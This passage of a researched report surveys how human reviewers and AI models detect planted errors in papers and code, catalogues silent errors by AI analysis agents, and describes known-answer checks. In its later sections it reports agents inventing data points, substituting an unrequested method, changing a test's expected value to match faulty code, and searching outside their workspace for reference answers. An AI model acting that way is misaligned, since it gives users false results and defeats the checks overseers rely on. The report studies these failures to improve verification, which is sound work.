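The Institute for Replication's reanalyses add little support to the idea that coding errors tend to favour the authors' hypothesis. About 14% of the test statistics went from significant to insignificant and only 3% went the other way, but the teams were mostly changing reasonable choices, not correcting errors. Journals' preference for significant results would also produce this imbalance, even if all the code were correct. A direct test would need an audit that recorded whether each coding error moved the result towards or away from the authors' hypothesis.

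## How well reviewers and AI readers find errors by inspection

The replication teams in economics and political science could report only the coding errors they noticed. Researchers measure how many errors readers miss by planting some in a paper, spreadsheet or program and counting how many the readers find.

### Journal reviewers and spreadsheet inspectors

*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, gave 607 of its own reviewers three published trial reports with nine major errors added. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine errors, or roughly a third, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

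The reviewers also differed from each other more than chance would explain. On one paper, the number of errors each reviewer found had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of spotting each error.

Reviewers miss some errors that take no special knowledge to find. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites an earlier test with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although the results varied enough between trials that a modest benefit remains possible.

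People who inspect spreadsheets do better, probably because they can see the whole calculation and know their job is to find mistakes. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, each working alone at first. They caught 63% of the errors in that phase. A later tally of eight such experiments, with 982 participants, gave the same figure.

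Adding readers helps less than one might expect. If each reader has a chance *p* of finding an error, and the readers miss errors independently, the chance that at least one of *k* readers finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 0.63 and three readers, this comes to 95%. The true figure is lower because some errors are hard for everyone, so readers tend to miss the same ones.

### AI systems that read papers

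*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Ten AI models had to list every error in each paper. OpenAI's o3 found the most, 21.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found about 6%. Only 6.1% of the problems that o3 reported matched an acknowledged error.

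Later models did somewhat better on a different test. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to insert errors that undermined a paper's main claim, producing 713 test cases with one inserted error each. Some papers appear twice. GPT 5 did best, ahead of DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ten passages it ranked as most suspicious included the error in 39.1% of cases, and its top three did so in 19.2%.

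The highest detection rate comes from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), which used the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in one reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and has the same model examine each one at length, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

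The 21.1% for o3 covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, and Son and colleagues graded the answers more strictly, so comparing it with this result doesn't show that detection quadrupled in a year. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of errors when given four attempts. Google was also testing its own tool, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the tool raised on these papers. Detection has probably improved, but the evidence comes from proofs, which readers can check using only what is on the page.

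AI systems find fewer errors when they have to write an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, and three systems based on Qwen3.5-397B mentioned it in 15% to 21%. The best system sometimes recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, explains that judging whether a paper contains any errors, as a reviewer must, is harder than finding an error is for a system that has been told there is one. The reviewer's task is also much closer to real use.

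### When a planted error isn't the only error

Abram proposes testing scientific AI systems by planting errors in published articles, but warns that scoring is harder than it looks. The system may find the planted error, miss it, object to a correct step, or find a genuine mistake that was already in the article. An automatic grader can't distinguish the last two outcomes, so it penalises the system for finding genuine mistakes.

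In SPOT, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a materials science paper gave a surface area in square centimetres instead of square metres, a 10,000-fold error. The paper's authors had not acknowledged the mistake, so the finding counted as a false alarm. Son and colleagues consider such cases very rare and saw only this one in their case studies.

False-alarm rates therefore depend heavily on who judges the reports. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel examined every problem that AI reviewers reported in unaltered papers. For most systems, the panel judged fewer than 10% of the reports clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Of those raised by the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates make the missing false-alarm count for Google's tool more important.

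Conversely, a planted change may be a legitimate alternative rather than an error. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test built on machine-learning experiments, guards against this by showing human reviewers the original and altered designs side by side. The reviewers choose the one they think is sounder, then learn what was changed and rate the planted flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

Abram also points out that crude errors are too easy to find. If someone flips one sign in a derivation, a reader can spot the contradiction without understanding the physics. He recommends errors that are consistent throughout the paper, such as a formula applied where it doesn't hold. Many tests instead plant errors that contradict other parts of the paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes 145 planted errors, including an abstract that claims a 2.5-fold speed-up when the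 results still give 2.25. A swapped column would have changed the abstract, tables and figures together, leaving no contradiction to find.

### What a reader can't see

In all these tests of paper reading, the evidence of the error is in the manuscript. Son and colleagues deliberately removed errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. That makes the test fair, but it also excludes most silent errors. The cases from earlier sections show how little a reader might have had to work with:

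| Error | Could a reader of the paper see it? | Could a reader of the code see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chang's flipped columns | No, the 2001 paper didn't mention the program | Yes |
| Reinhart and Rogoff's missing rows | Only a hint, in averages that didn't match | Yes, in the spreadsheet |
| Swapped groups in the COPD trial | No | Yes, if the reader knew what the original codes meant |
| Reversed political attitudes | Only as a surprising correlation | No, the analysis followed the faulty codebook |
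| OPERA's loose plug | No | No |

Even a skilled reviewer cannot find a swapped column in an unpublished program. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 30% of errors that were visible, so the rate for silent errors must be much lower.

### Teams that could read the code

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an Institute for Replication experiment that gave teams the code and data as well as the paper. During 2024, the organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams used no AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for coding errors and propose further analyses. The organisers already knew of errors in every study.

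| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Known errors missed (approximate) | 78% | 82% | 93% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the overall average, 84.6%, and the estimated differences between the groups. Even the human-only teams missed most of the errors that earlier readers had found. If there were also errors that nobody had found, the true miss rate was higher.

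Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted teams, but the gap of four percentage points in known errors could easily be due to chance. The case against AI assistance is therefore weaker than the row on major errors suggests. ChatGPT's main weakness was overlooking errors, and the AI-led teams did not report significantly more false ones.

These miss rates can't be used directly in the earlier formula for the true share of faulty papers. Dividing the audits' 25% by a detection rate of 22% would give more than 100%. An audit counts a paper as faulty if a team finds any error in it, while this experiment measured the share of individual errors that teams found. The teams in the experiment also had only a day to do three tasks.

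The AI results are also out of date, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two newer coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that such agents are becoming reliable at rerunning established analyses. But rerunning an analysis isn't the same as finding its bugs, and nobody seems to have repeated the error-finding part of the earlier experiment with newer agents.

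Some newer AI systems have found silent errors by reading code. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of time-series analyses caught errors that human reviewers had not raised. In some projects the data had been loaded in reverse order, and in others a calculation ran on simulated data instead of real data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One of them described an AI reviewer that had read the code behind a brain-imaging paper and found that it ran 68 fixed iterations of a test, one for each brain region, instead of the 1,000 random iterations the paper claimed. Nobody knows how many other errors the AI reviewers missed in the same work.

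*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares the errors AI models found with 24 problems that experts had corrected in a set of data-analysis tasks. In one, a program dropped data and the instructions didn't mention it. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified 13 of the 24, and five models together identified 20.

### Repeated readings and false alarms

To test how many more errors repeated reading finds, Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave 110 faulty Python functions and 150 correct ones to GPT-5.6 Terra. The model caught 10.7% of the faulty functions in one reading and 30.0% across eight. If the readings had missed errors independently, eight would have caught about 60%. Across the eight readings, the model also objected to 16.0% of the correct functions.

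Some of the misses may have been due to the written specifications rather than the readers. Three families of models failed to flag 57 of the faulty functions, and two AI raters judged that in 44 of these the specification didn't determine the correct output.

Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on how often the model flagged scientific code as faulty. After eight readings, it had flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, partly because it flagged single steps of a calculation for not solving the whole problem. When the instructions named the step, it flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs and 36.0% of the correct ones.

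In a single reading with the better instructions, the model flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of correct ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are faulty. The model would flag about 62 of those and about 178 of the 900 correct programs, so only about one warning in four would be right. A team with time to check every warning may accept this, but a busy team will probably start to ignore the warnings.

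### Reading compared with running a check

No published study seems to compare reading with known-answer checks on the same silent errors in research. Three from 2026 come close.

Dong compared an AI reader with fixed checks written in code. One check traced every number in a report back to its source file. It flagged all 49 reports in which the numbers did not match, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong result. The AI reader flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21.

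For faulty data sets, the fixed checks came from the data's documentation:

| Who flagged the data set | Faulty data sets |
|---|---|
| Both the fixed checks and the AI reader | 45 |
| Only the fixed checks | 47 |
| Only the AI reader | 20 |
| Neither | 28 |

The two methods complement each other, but Dong was testing his own system. Tracing numbers to a file is also only a consistency check, so it cannot detect an error that is already in the file. A known-answer check might have caught some of the 25.

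*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system that stopped 64 of 65 planted code defects. Automatic checks stopped 18, and an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the remaining 47. Because the reviewer wasn't given the first 18, the two methods weren't tested on the same errors. The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes with no planted defect, mostly on the grounds that their tests were inadequate. Most of its objections were about real weaknesses.

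The closest comparison, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), used a true known-answer check. It planted flaws in 24 models that predict patients' outcomes, reversing the effect of a risk factor in eight of them. A script with a list of established risk factors and the known direction of their effects found all 24 flaws. A language model found 23 and missed the other in all three attempts. That flaw was the smallest reversal, so it may have been too small for the language model's tests to reveal. However, the script was built in a way that almost guaranteed a good score. More importantly, the language model was also running tests. It didn't read any code, but sent invented patients to the prediction models and judged the answers.

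In one controlled software engineering experiment on ordinary programs, running the programs on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification detected more errors than reading the code did, and the two methods tended to find different errors. But those specifications stated the right answer, and a research analysis often has no such specification.

A similar experiment on research code would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could plant errors in correct analyses, such as a swapped column or a formula range that misses some rows, then have some analysts read the code and others spend the same amount of time running known-answer checks. The second group would have to choose their checks without knowing the error, and both groups would also need error-free copies to measure false alarms. Jeffrey's two crystallography data sets would suit this experiment because each exists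 in a correct and a reversed version.

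## Silent errors observed when AI agents analyse data

AI agents also make silent errors when they analyse data. Researchers can count these errors on benchmark tasks, where they already know the correct answers. Yan and colleagues counted them on 1,054 tasks that required an agent to work with data files and produce a result. The agents they compared all ran on the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

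One of these agents, DS-STAR, repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results as it works, but it still scored zero on 580 tasks. The researchers examined those runs and found that in 405 of them (38% of all tasks), DS-STAR had delivered a normal-looking but incorrect result without reporting a failure. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers examined only the runs that scored zero, and partly correct answers can also contain silent errors.

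### Checking each step before it runs

Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, made 289 silent errors on the same tasks (27%). The agent must submit each step in a fixed format that names the operation and the tables involved, and RADAR compares the step with what it has already recorded about those tables.

For example, an agent calculating total sales in the United States might keep only the rows where the country is "United States", when the table uses "USA". No rows match, and the total is zero or blank, depending on the software. RADAR stops the step and shows the agent the values in the column, "USA" and "Canada". It does this only when it has a complete list of those values, because a preview of a few rows can't prove that "United States" is absent. A similar check stops the merge that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows.

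These are consistency checks, so they can't tell whether the agent chose the right data. If the agent selects "Canada" for a question about the United States, the value exists and the step passes. The results fit this limitation:

| Silent errors, as a share of delivered answers | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation of data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
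| All types | 41.8% | 28.1% |

RADAR's checks account for only part of the improvement. RADAR also searches the files for relevant passages and records where each came from. Removing the checks raised its silent errors from 289 to 377, while removing the search raised them to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made.

Some of the tasks are hard for people too. On one set of 104 tasks, human experts averaged 0.768 out of 1, compared with 0.723 for RADAR and 0.484 for DS-STAR. The scores don't show how many of the experts' mistakes were silent.

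### Wrong curves and an impossible galaxy

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent for astrophysics. The first 14 tasks used CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. They ran each of these tasks ten times with each of three set-ups (420 runs) and compared the resulting curves with reference solutions.

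| Set-up | Average score (0 to 1) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | About 0 | No valid output in about 91% of runs |
| CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation | 0.15 | Wrong computation in about 47% of runs |
| CMBAgent with the documentation | 0.85 | Silent failures on two of the 14 tasks |

A "wrong computation" here means the code ran with mostly correct settings but produced an inaccurate curve. The language model alone usually failed in an obvious way. CMBAgent could revise its code over up to 50 rounds, and many of its failures were silent. This makes sense because an agent that revises its code until it runs will fix the mistakes that cause crashes and leave the others.

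One of the two failures that remained with the documentation involved a plotting convention. Cosmologists often multiply the strength of the background's pattern at each angular scale, labelled ℓ, by ℓ(ℓ+1)/2π before plotting it. CAMB applies this factor unless the user sets an option called *raw_cl*. The task needed the unmultiplied values, but most runs left the option out, which made the results about 100,000 times too large. The factor varies with scale, from 0.95 at ℓ = 2 to about 159,000 at ℓ = 1,000, so an analyst who compared only the first value with a known answer could easily miss the error.

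In the other failure, the agent correctly calculated a separate value for each scale and then replaced them all with their average. According to Rawat and Flek, the documentation did not specify the units or the final processing for these quantities.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about newer agents. The study is more useful for showing how the errors arose.

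Rawat and Flek also ran CMBAgent five times on each of four research problems. One was to estimate the mass and concentration of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198. The mass estimates ranged from about 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>12.9</sup> times the mass of the Sun, a factor of roughly 800. The published estimate of the concentration, a measure of how tightly the dark matter is packed towards the centre, is 6.8 ± 2.0. Two runs gave concentrations below 2, and a third gave about 30, the highest value the fit allowed. Rawat and Flek judged these three values unphysical, but the agent presented them without a warning.

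Anyone who compared the five runs would have seen that something was wrong. Repeating the analysis would not have exposed the error in another problem, which used the brightness of exploding stars to estimate both the share of dark energy in the universe and the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe expands. All four completed runs gave nearly the same share of dark energy, close to the published value. But these data can't determine the Hubble constant unless the true brightness of the stars is known from another source. The agent's estimate only reflected the range it had started with, 50 to 90. The middle of that range, 70, is close to what astronomers measure by other methods, so the estimate would have looked sensible.

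Rawat and Flek say the agent estimated the Hubble constant without authorisation. That seems unfair, because the instructions they print include this task. The agent's mistake was to report the value as a measurement without warning that the data could not support it.

### A correct result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also calculate something correctly but misunderstand why it works. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked them to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 did the task 20 times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it four times each.

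Eulig looked for runs in which the agent's own data reproduced its result but did not support its explanation. Either the data contradicted the explanation, or the agent claimed that the explanation held far beyond the conditions it had tested. This happened in 4 of the 20 Claude runs and 3 of the 8 Gemini runs.

Three of the Claude runs contained the same mistake. The agents measured the share of an event's photons that arrived in roughly the first quarter of the time between its first and last photons. At 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the measure separated the particles, but the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. Muons produce the sharper burst, with 37% of their photons in the same data arriving within one nanosecond of the first, compared with 17% for electrons.

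The measure misled the agents because the time range depends on the last photon. A typical electron event had about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a very late one. Two invented events show the effect:

| Particle | Photon arrival times (ns) | First quarter of the range | Share in the first quarter | Share in the first ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0, 0.5, 8, 16 | 4 ns | 50% | 50% |
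| Electron | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 60 | 15 ns | 90% | 10% |

The electron's last photon extends the range so far that the other nine all fall in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, both shares were 51%.

The agents calculated the shares correctly, so a known-answer check on the calculation would have passed. Their mistaken explanation would cause problems when someone used it to predict what happens at another distance or to design a better detector.

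In the remaining Claude case, Eulig had included a false claim in the instructions, that electrons produce more early light. The agent tested this claim, rejected it, and recommended using the spread of the arrival times instead. It said that the muon's path produces a spread of 10 to 15 ns, but did not check this against the data. Its own table gave 6.73 ns for muons at 10 metres, hardly different from the 6.52 ns for electrons.

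These counts show that the problem occurs but can't establish how common it is, because Eulig classified the runs alone and each Claude version of the task had only five. Instructions that made the agent plan its plots and challenge its conclusions seemed to help Claude, with no cases in five runs, but both Gemini runs with the same instructions went wrong. Eulig devised two checks that flagged all seven cases. One tests the explanation at another distance, and the other recalculates the share in the first nanosecond. Because Eulig designed both after classifying the runs, these results don't show how well the checks would work on new runs.

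### A missing term and invented data points

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors from practical work at Idaho National Laboratory, where the team used AI agents to extend a program called TMAP8. The program simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials.

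In one project, Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model had to reproduce a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic. Neutrons had damaged the ceramic and created defects that trap tritium. Heating repairs the defects and sets the tritium free. In simplified form, the model needs

change in trapped tritium = capture − escape − *k* × trapped tritium

where the last term represents tritium released as defects heal. The agent left this term out. As a result, the simulation overestimated the amount of trapped tritium and did not respond properly to healing.

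Bhave and colleagues report that the agent copied the mistake from the original publication, which had left out a term. Automated checks alone did not find the mistake, which took critical human review and extensive testing to uncover. Comparing the code with the publication would not have revealed it, because both lacked the term. Similarly, the political psychologists could not have corrected their results by rereading the faulty codebook.

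The team also tuned the model's parameters to match measurements, which reduced the typical mismatch from 23.1% to 9.2%. A good fit after tuning is only weak evidence that the equation is complete, because other parameters can compensate for a missing term. Chang's group had similarly improved the fit of a wrong protein structure by giving the model more freedom.

In the other project, Codex with ChatGPT 5.4 had to read data points from a published graph of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten. It captured some of the trends, but it ignored some points and invented others, and it expressed no doubt about the result. The team eventually read the graph by hand. If nobody had noticed the errors, the team would have judged the simulation against invented points and could have rejected a correct one.

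### Familiar mistakes

Many of these errors resemble the human cases. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) attributes 14.5% of language models' errors on physics tasks to choosing the wrong variable. Often the model recalled the right equation but matched it to the wrong quantity or unit. Yan and colleagues describe an agent that silently lost a year of data by joining two tables and keeping only the matching rows.

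| Mechanism | Human case | Similar error by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | Chang's swapped reflections | The right physics equation with the wrong variable |
| Wrong subset | Five countries missing from an average | A year lost when an agent joined two tables |
| Wrong convention | Reversed codebook for political attitudes | Cosmic background values with an unwanted factor |
| Wrong input | Faulty economic data for Uzbekistan | An equation copied from a paper that lacked a term |

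The errors in the first three rows need much the same checks as before, because a check for a missing year works the same way whether a person or an agent lost it. The error in the last row depends more on how an agent treats information from elsewhere.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this by tampering with the output of the tools that agents use to query data. They exchanged labels, reversed signs and swapped treatment and control groups. In one example, a tool reported the correct highest revenue, $450,000, but attached it to the wrong store. The agent could have found the mistake by checking the original table, which was still correct and available, and tables in the main tests had at most 12 rows.

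On 118 tasks with a GPT model, three agent frameworks answered 92% to 99% correctly with unaltered tools, but only 59% to 67% when the tools were tampered with. Accuracy also depended on the model. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini got between 32% and 62% right with the same three frameworks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got between 68% and 85%. When the tampering continued throughout a task, some agents ran a further check and still accepted the wrong answer.

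This experiment measures how agents respond to a planted error, not how often their tools make one. But it suggests that an agent would be unlikely to notice a swap like the one in the COPD trial if the wrong labels came from software that seemed to work.

### Errors that are less familiar

Invented data are the clearest difference. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), an agent found that the raw measurements for a protein study were missing and built a simulated analysis from other files. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a test on large biological data sets, made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of Grok 4.3's classified failures and at most 7% of any other model's.

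Researchers invent data too, and investigators found that Potti had altered patients' records at Duke. When a person does this it is misconduct, so an audit of honest mistakes would leave it out. But an agent may invent data during routine work because a file is missing or a graph is hard to read. Anyone checking an agent's analysis therefore has to ask whether each number came from a real measurement, which they would seldom need to ask of a trusted colleague.

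Agents may also replace the method they were supposed to use. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code. In one attempt, the agent ran into time limits when training had completed only 1% of its steps, so it replaced the planning method under study with a simpler standard one. Even if the new program had run without errors, its results would have been about a different method. Three of the four attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

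*EpiBench* (2026), which tests the analysis of chemical marks on DNA and related data, reports that agents sometimes calculated the correct result but submitted another. In other cases, they preferred a familiar explanation from the literature to the one that the files supported. Chang's group may have made this second error before agents did, when it interpreted its later maps.

An agent's mistakes can also change from run to run. Chang's program swapped the same columns for years, so one test with a known crystal could have exposed the fault in all five papers. An agent usually writes new code each time, so a correct run is weak evidence that the next one will be correct. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 microscope-image analysis tasks and found that scores varied more between repeated runs of one agent than between different agents.

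### Benchmarks have answer keys

Almost all of these counts depend on knowing the right answer. Yan and colleagues found DS-STAR's silent errors by starting with tasks that scored zero, and Rawat and Flek compared CMBAgent's output with reference curves and published values. A researcher with a new question has no such score or reference, and DS-STAR's 405 wrong results would have looked much like its correct ones.

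Judging an analysis by its methods may not reveal a silent error. Pan and colleagues had an AI model rate each run's choice of method and quality control against a list written by experts. Without the correct answers, neither this rating nor the time the agent spent could be used to tell correct runs from wrong ones.

Experts can sometimes identify silent errors without an answer key. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), human experts classified errors as silent or obvious. They found silent errors in all five runs of a basic version of the system on a task about the movement of lithium ions. In a task about depositing copper, runs with stronger language models had two obvious errors and no silent ones. The experts could recognise wrong results because they already understood these materials well, and recognising errors is harder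 when the result is new.

An answer key can also make a reasonable choice look like an error. If a benchmark included the debt study and its key weighted every year equally, an agent that weighted every country equally would score zero, and an auditor might count its answer as a silent error.

DS-STAR's 38% can't be compared with the coding errors that replication teams found in about a quarter of economics and political science papers. Benchmark designers often choose difficult tasks, and every silent error in the 38% led to a wrong final answer, while some of the coding errors did not affect a study's conclusions. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same analyses and check both sets of results in the same way.

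## Designing known-answer checks for AI-run analyses

An agent can check its own analysis by writing dozens of tests for its code in a few minutes. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured how well this works for finite-element programs, which engineers use to calculate how solid objects bend, stretch and vibrate. These programs divide an object into a mesh of small pieces and solve the equations for all the pieces together.

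The researchers wrote 17 tasks, each with a detailed description of the required inputs, outputs and equations. Fifteen language models first wrote each program in one go, without running it. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87% of its programs correct. Six models then worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each attempted every task five times in a minimal set-up called SimpleAgent and five times in OpenHands, a general framework for coding agents. A separate evaluator compared the output of each submitted program with that of a reference program.

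The 1,020 attempts led to 926 submissions, and 249 of these (27%) failed the evaluator's checks. The failure rate ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent had run its own checks in all 249 cases. Some agents had changed the code after their last test, so 27% is an approximate failure rate for programs that had passed the agent's own tests.

### How the agents' own tests failed

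Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 cases into six categories, which overlap:

| What went wrong | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases too narrow | 182 (73%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Checks too general | 175 (70%) | GLM-5.2 took general properties, such as symmetry, as confirmation that its program was correct |
| Code and test shared a mistake | 71 (29%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the wrong meaning in both |
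| Agent changed the test to fit the output | 30 (12%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its faulty program |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 15 (6%) | GPT-5.6 Luna's last revision produced an impossible negative strain |
| Tolerance too loose | 11 (4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed |

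Three AI models assigned the categories, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed, so these shares are less certain than the 27%.

The two most common failures occurred together in 137 cases, and both are failures of sensitivity. Suppose a program calculates the area of a four-sided piece by multiplying the lengths of two neighbouring sides. It correctly returns 1 for a square with sides of 1. It also returns 1 if the piece leans so that its sides meet at 60°, although the true area is then 0.87. An agent that tests only squares will never find this mistake.

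A check that is too general can miss an error even on the right test case. A finite-element program builds a *stiffness matrix*, a table of the forces that arise at each point of the mesh when another point moves. For an ordinary elastic object, this table must be symmetric. If the program mistakenly doubles every entry, the simulated object is twice as stiff as the real one, but the table is still symmetric, so a symmetry check won't detect the error.

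### Why one misunderstanding shapes both the code and the test

Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and subtracts the drug reading from the placebo reading instead of the reverse. It tests the code on a drug reading of 10 and a placebo reading of 3, separately works out that the answer should be −7, and the code returns −7. The agent didn't copy the expected answer from the code's output, but the test still fails the independence condition because both calculations come from the same misunderstanding.

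In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming problems, then had the models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program exposed about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, exposed 25%. Both rates are low partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to expose.

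Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 78% more tests when it could see the faulty code and was told to question its first attempt than when it had only the task description, but those tests exposed fewer faults. Once a model could see the code, adding the task description improved detection by only about two percentage points. This suggests that the models took their expected answers mainly from the code.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses its own tests to guide its programming. Most of the system's failures were programs that passed those tests but failed hidden ones. When a program fails a test, an agent can change either one, so the program can end up passing a test that expects a wrong answer. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the results.

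Using a different AI model for the tests helps only partly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models and found that they failed the same tests far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, ran 48 agent-written versions of one program on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which every agent had read. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

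Hamdi and colleagues also tried a pair of agents. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. Only the tester could submit the program, and only after it had passed all the tests. With GPT-6 Astra writing the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them, 79 of 85 programs were correct, the best result in the study. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct.

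The 16 wrong programs had therefore passed every test in a suite written by a different model. The study also didn't run either model as a single agent, so it can't show how much the separate tester contributed. Fable's programs were correct 88% of the time with a tester, hardly better than the 87% it achieved in one attempt without running anything.

### A check for an average by group

A person can supply the missing independence. Suppose an agent has to compare a drug with a placebo, using a file with one row per patient. Its code must average the outcome in each group, then subtract the placebo average from the drug average. Before looking at the agent's code, someone who understands the study prepares a small test file in the same format as the real one:

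| Patient | Group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placebo | 2 |
| 2 | Placebo | 5 |
| 3 | Drug | 10 |
| 4 | Drug | 23 |
| 5 | Placebo | (blank) |
| 6 | Drug | 57 |
| 7 | Placebo | 11 |

The drug average is (10 + 23 + 57)/3 = 30. Patient 5 has no result, so the placebo average is (2 + 5 + 11)/3 = 6. The difference must be +24, with three patients counted in each group. The person writes down these answers and a tolerance of 0.01 for rounding. Setting the tolerance now prevents anyone from widening it later to excuse a mismatch.

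The outcomes are all different because identical values can hide mistakes. For example, a column of threes doesn't expose a formula that misses rows, but the numbers 1 to 20 do. The file labels the groups in words, and the drug patients clearly do better, so the correct sign of the answer is known.

The person keeps the expected answers where the agent can't read them. According to *Building to the Test* (2026), if an agent can use its checker while it works, a passing score doesn't mean it built what was asked for. An agent that keeps revising until it gets +24 may end up with code that works only for these seven patients. Putting the answers in a neighbouring folder isn't enough, since some agents in preliminary runs of the finite-element study looked outside their workspace for the reference programs.

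When the agent finishes, the person freezes the code by saving a copy and recording its *hash*, a short string calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. The person then runs this copy on the test file and, if it passes, on the real file, changing only the file name. This prevents the agent from revising the code between the test and the analysis. The test file must also go through the same data cleaning as the real file. Otherwise the check covers only part of the processing, like the OPERA calibration that stopped at the surface.

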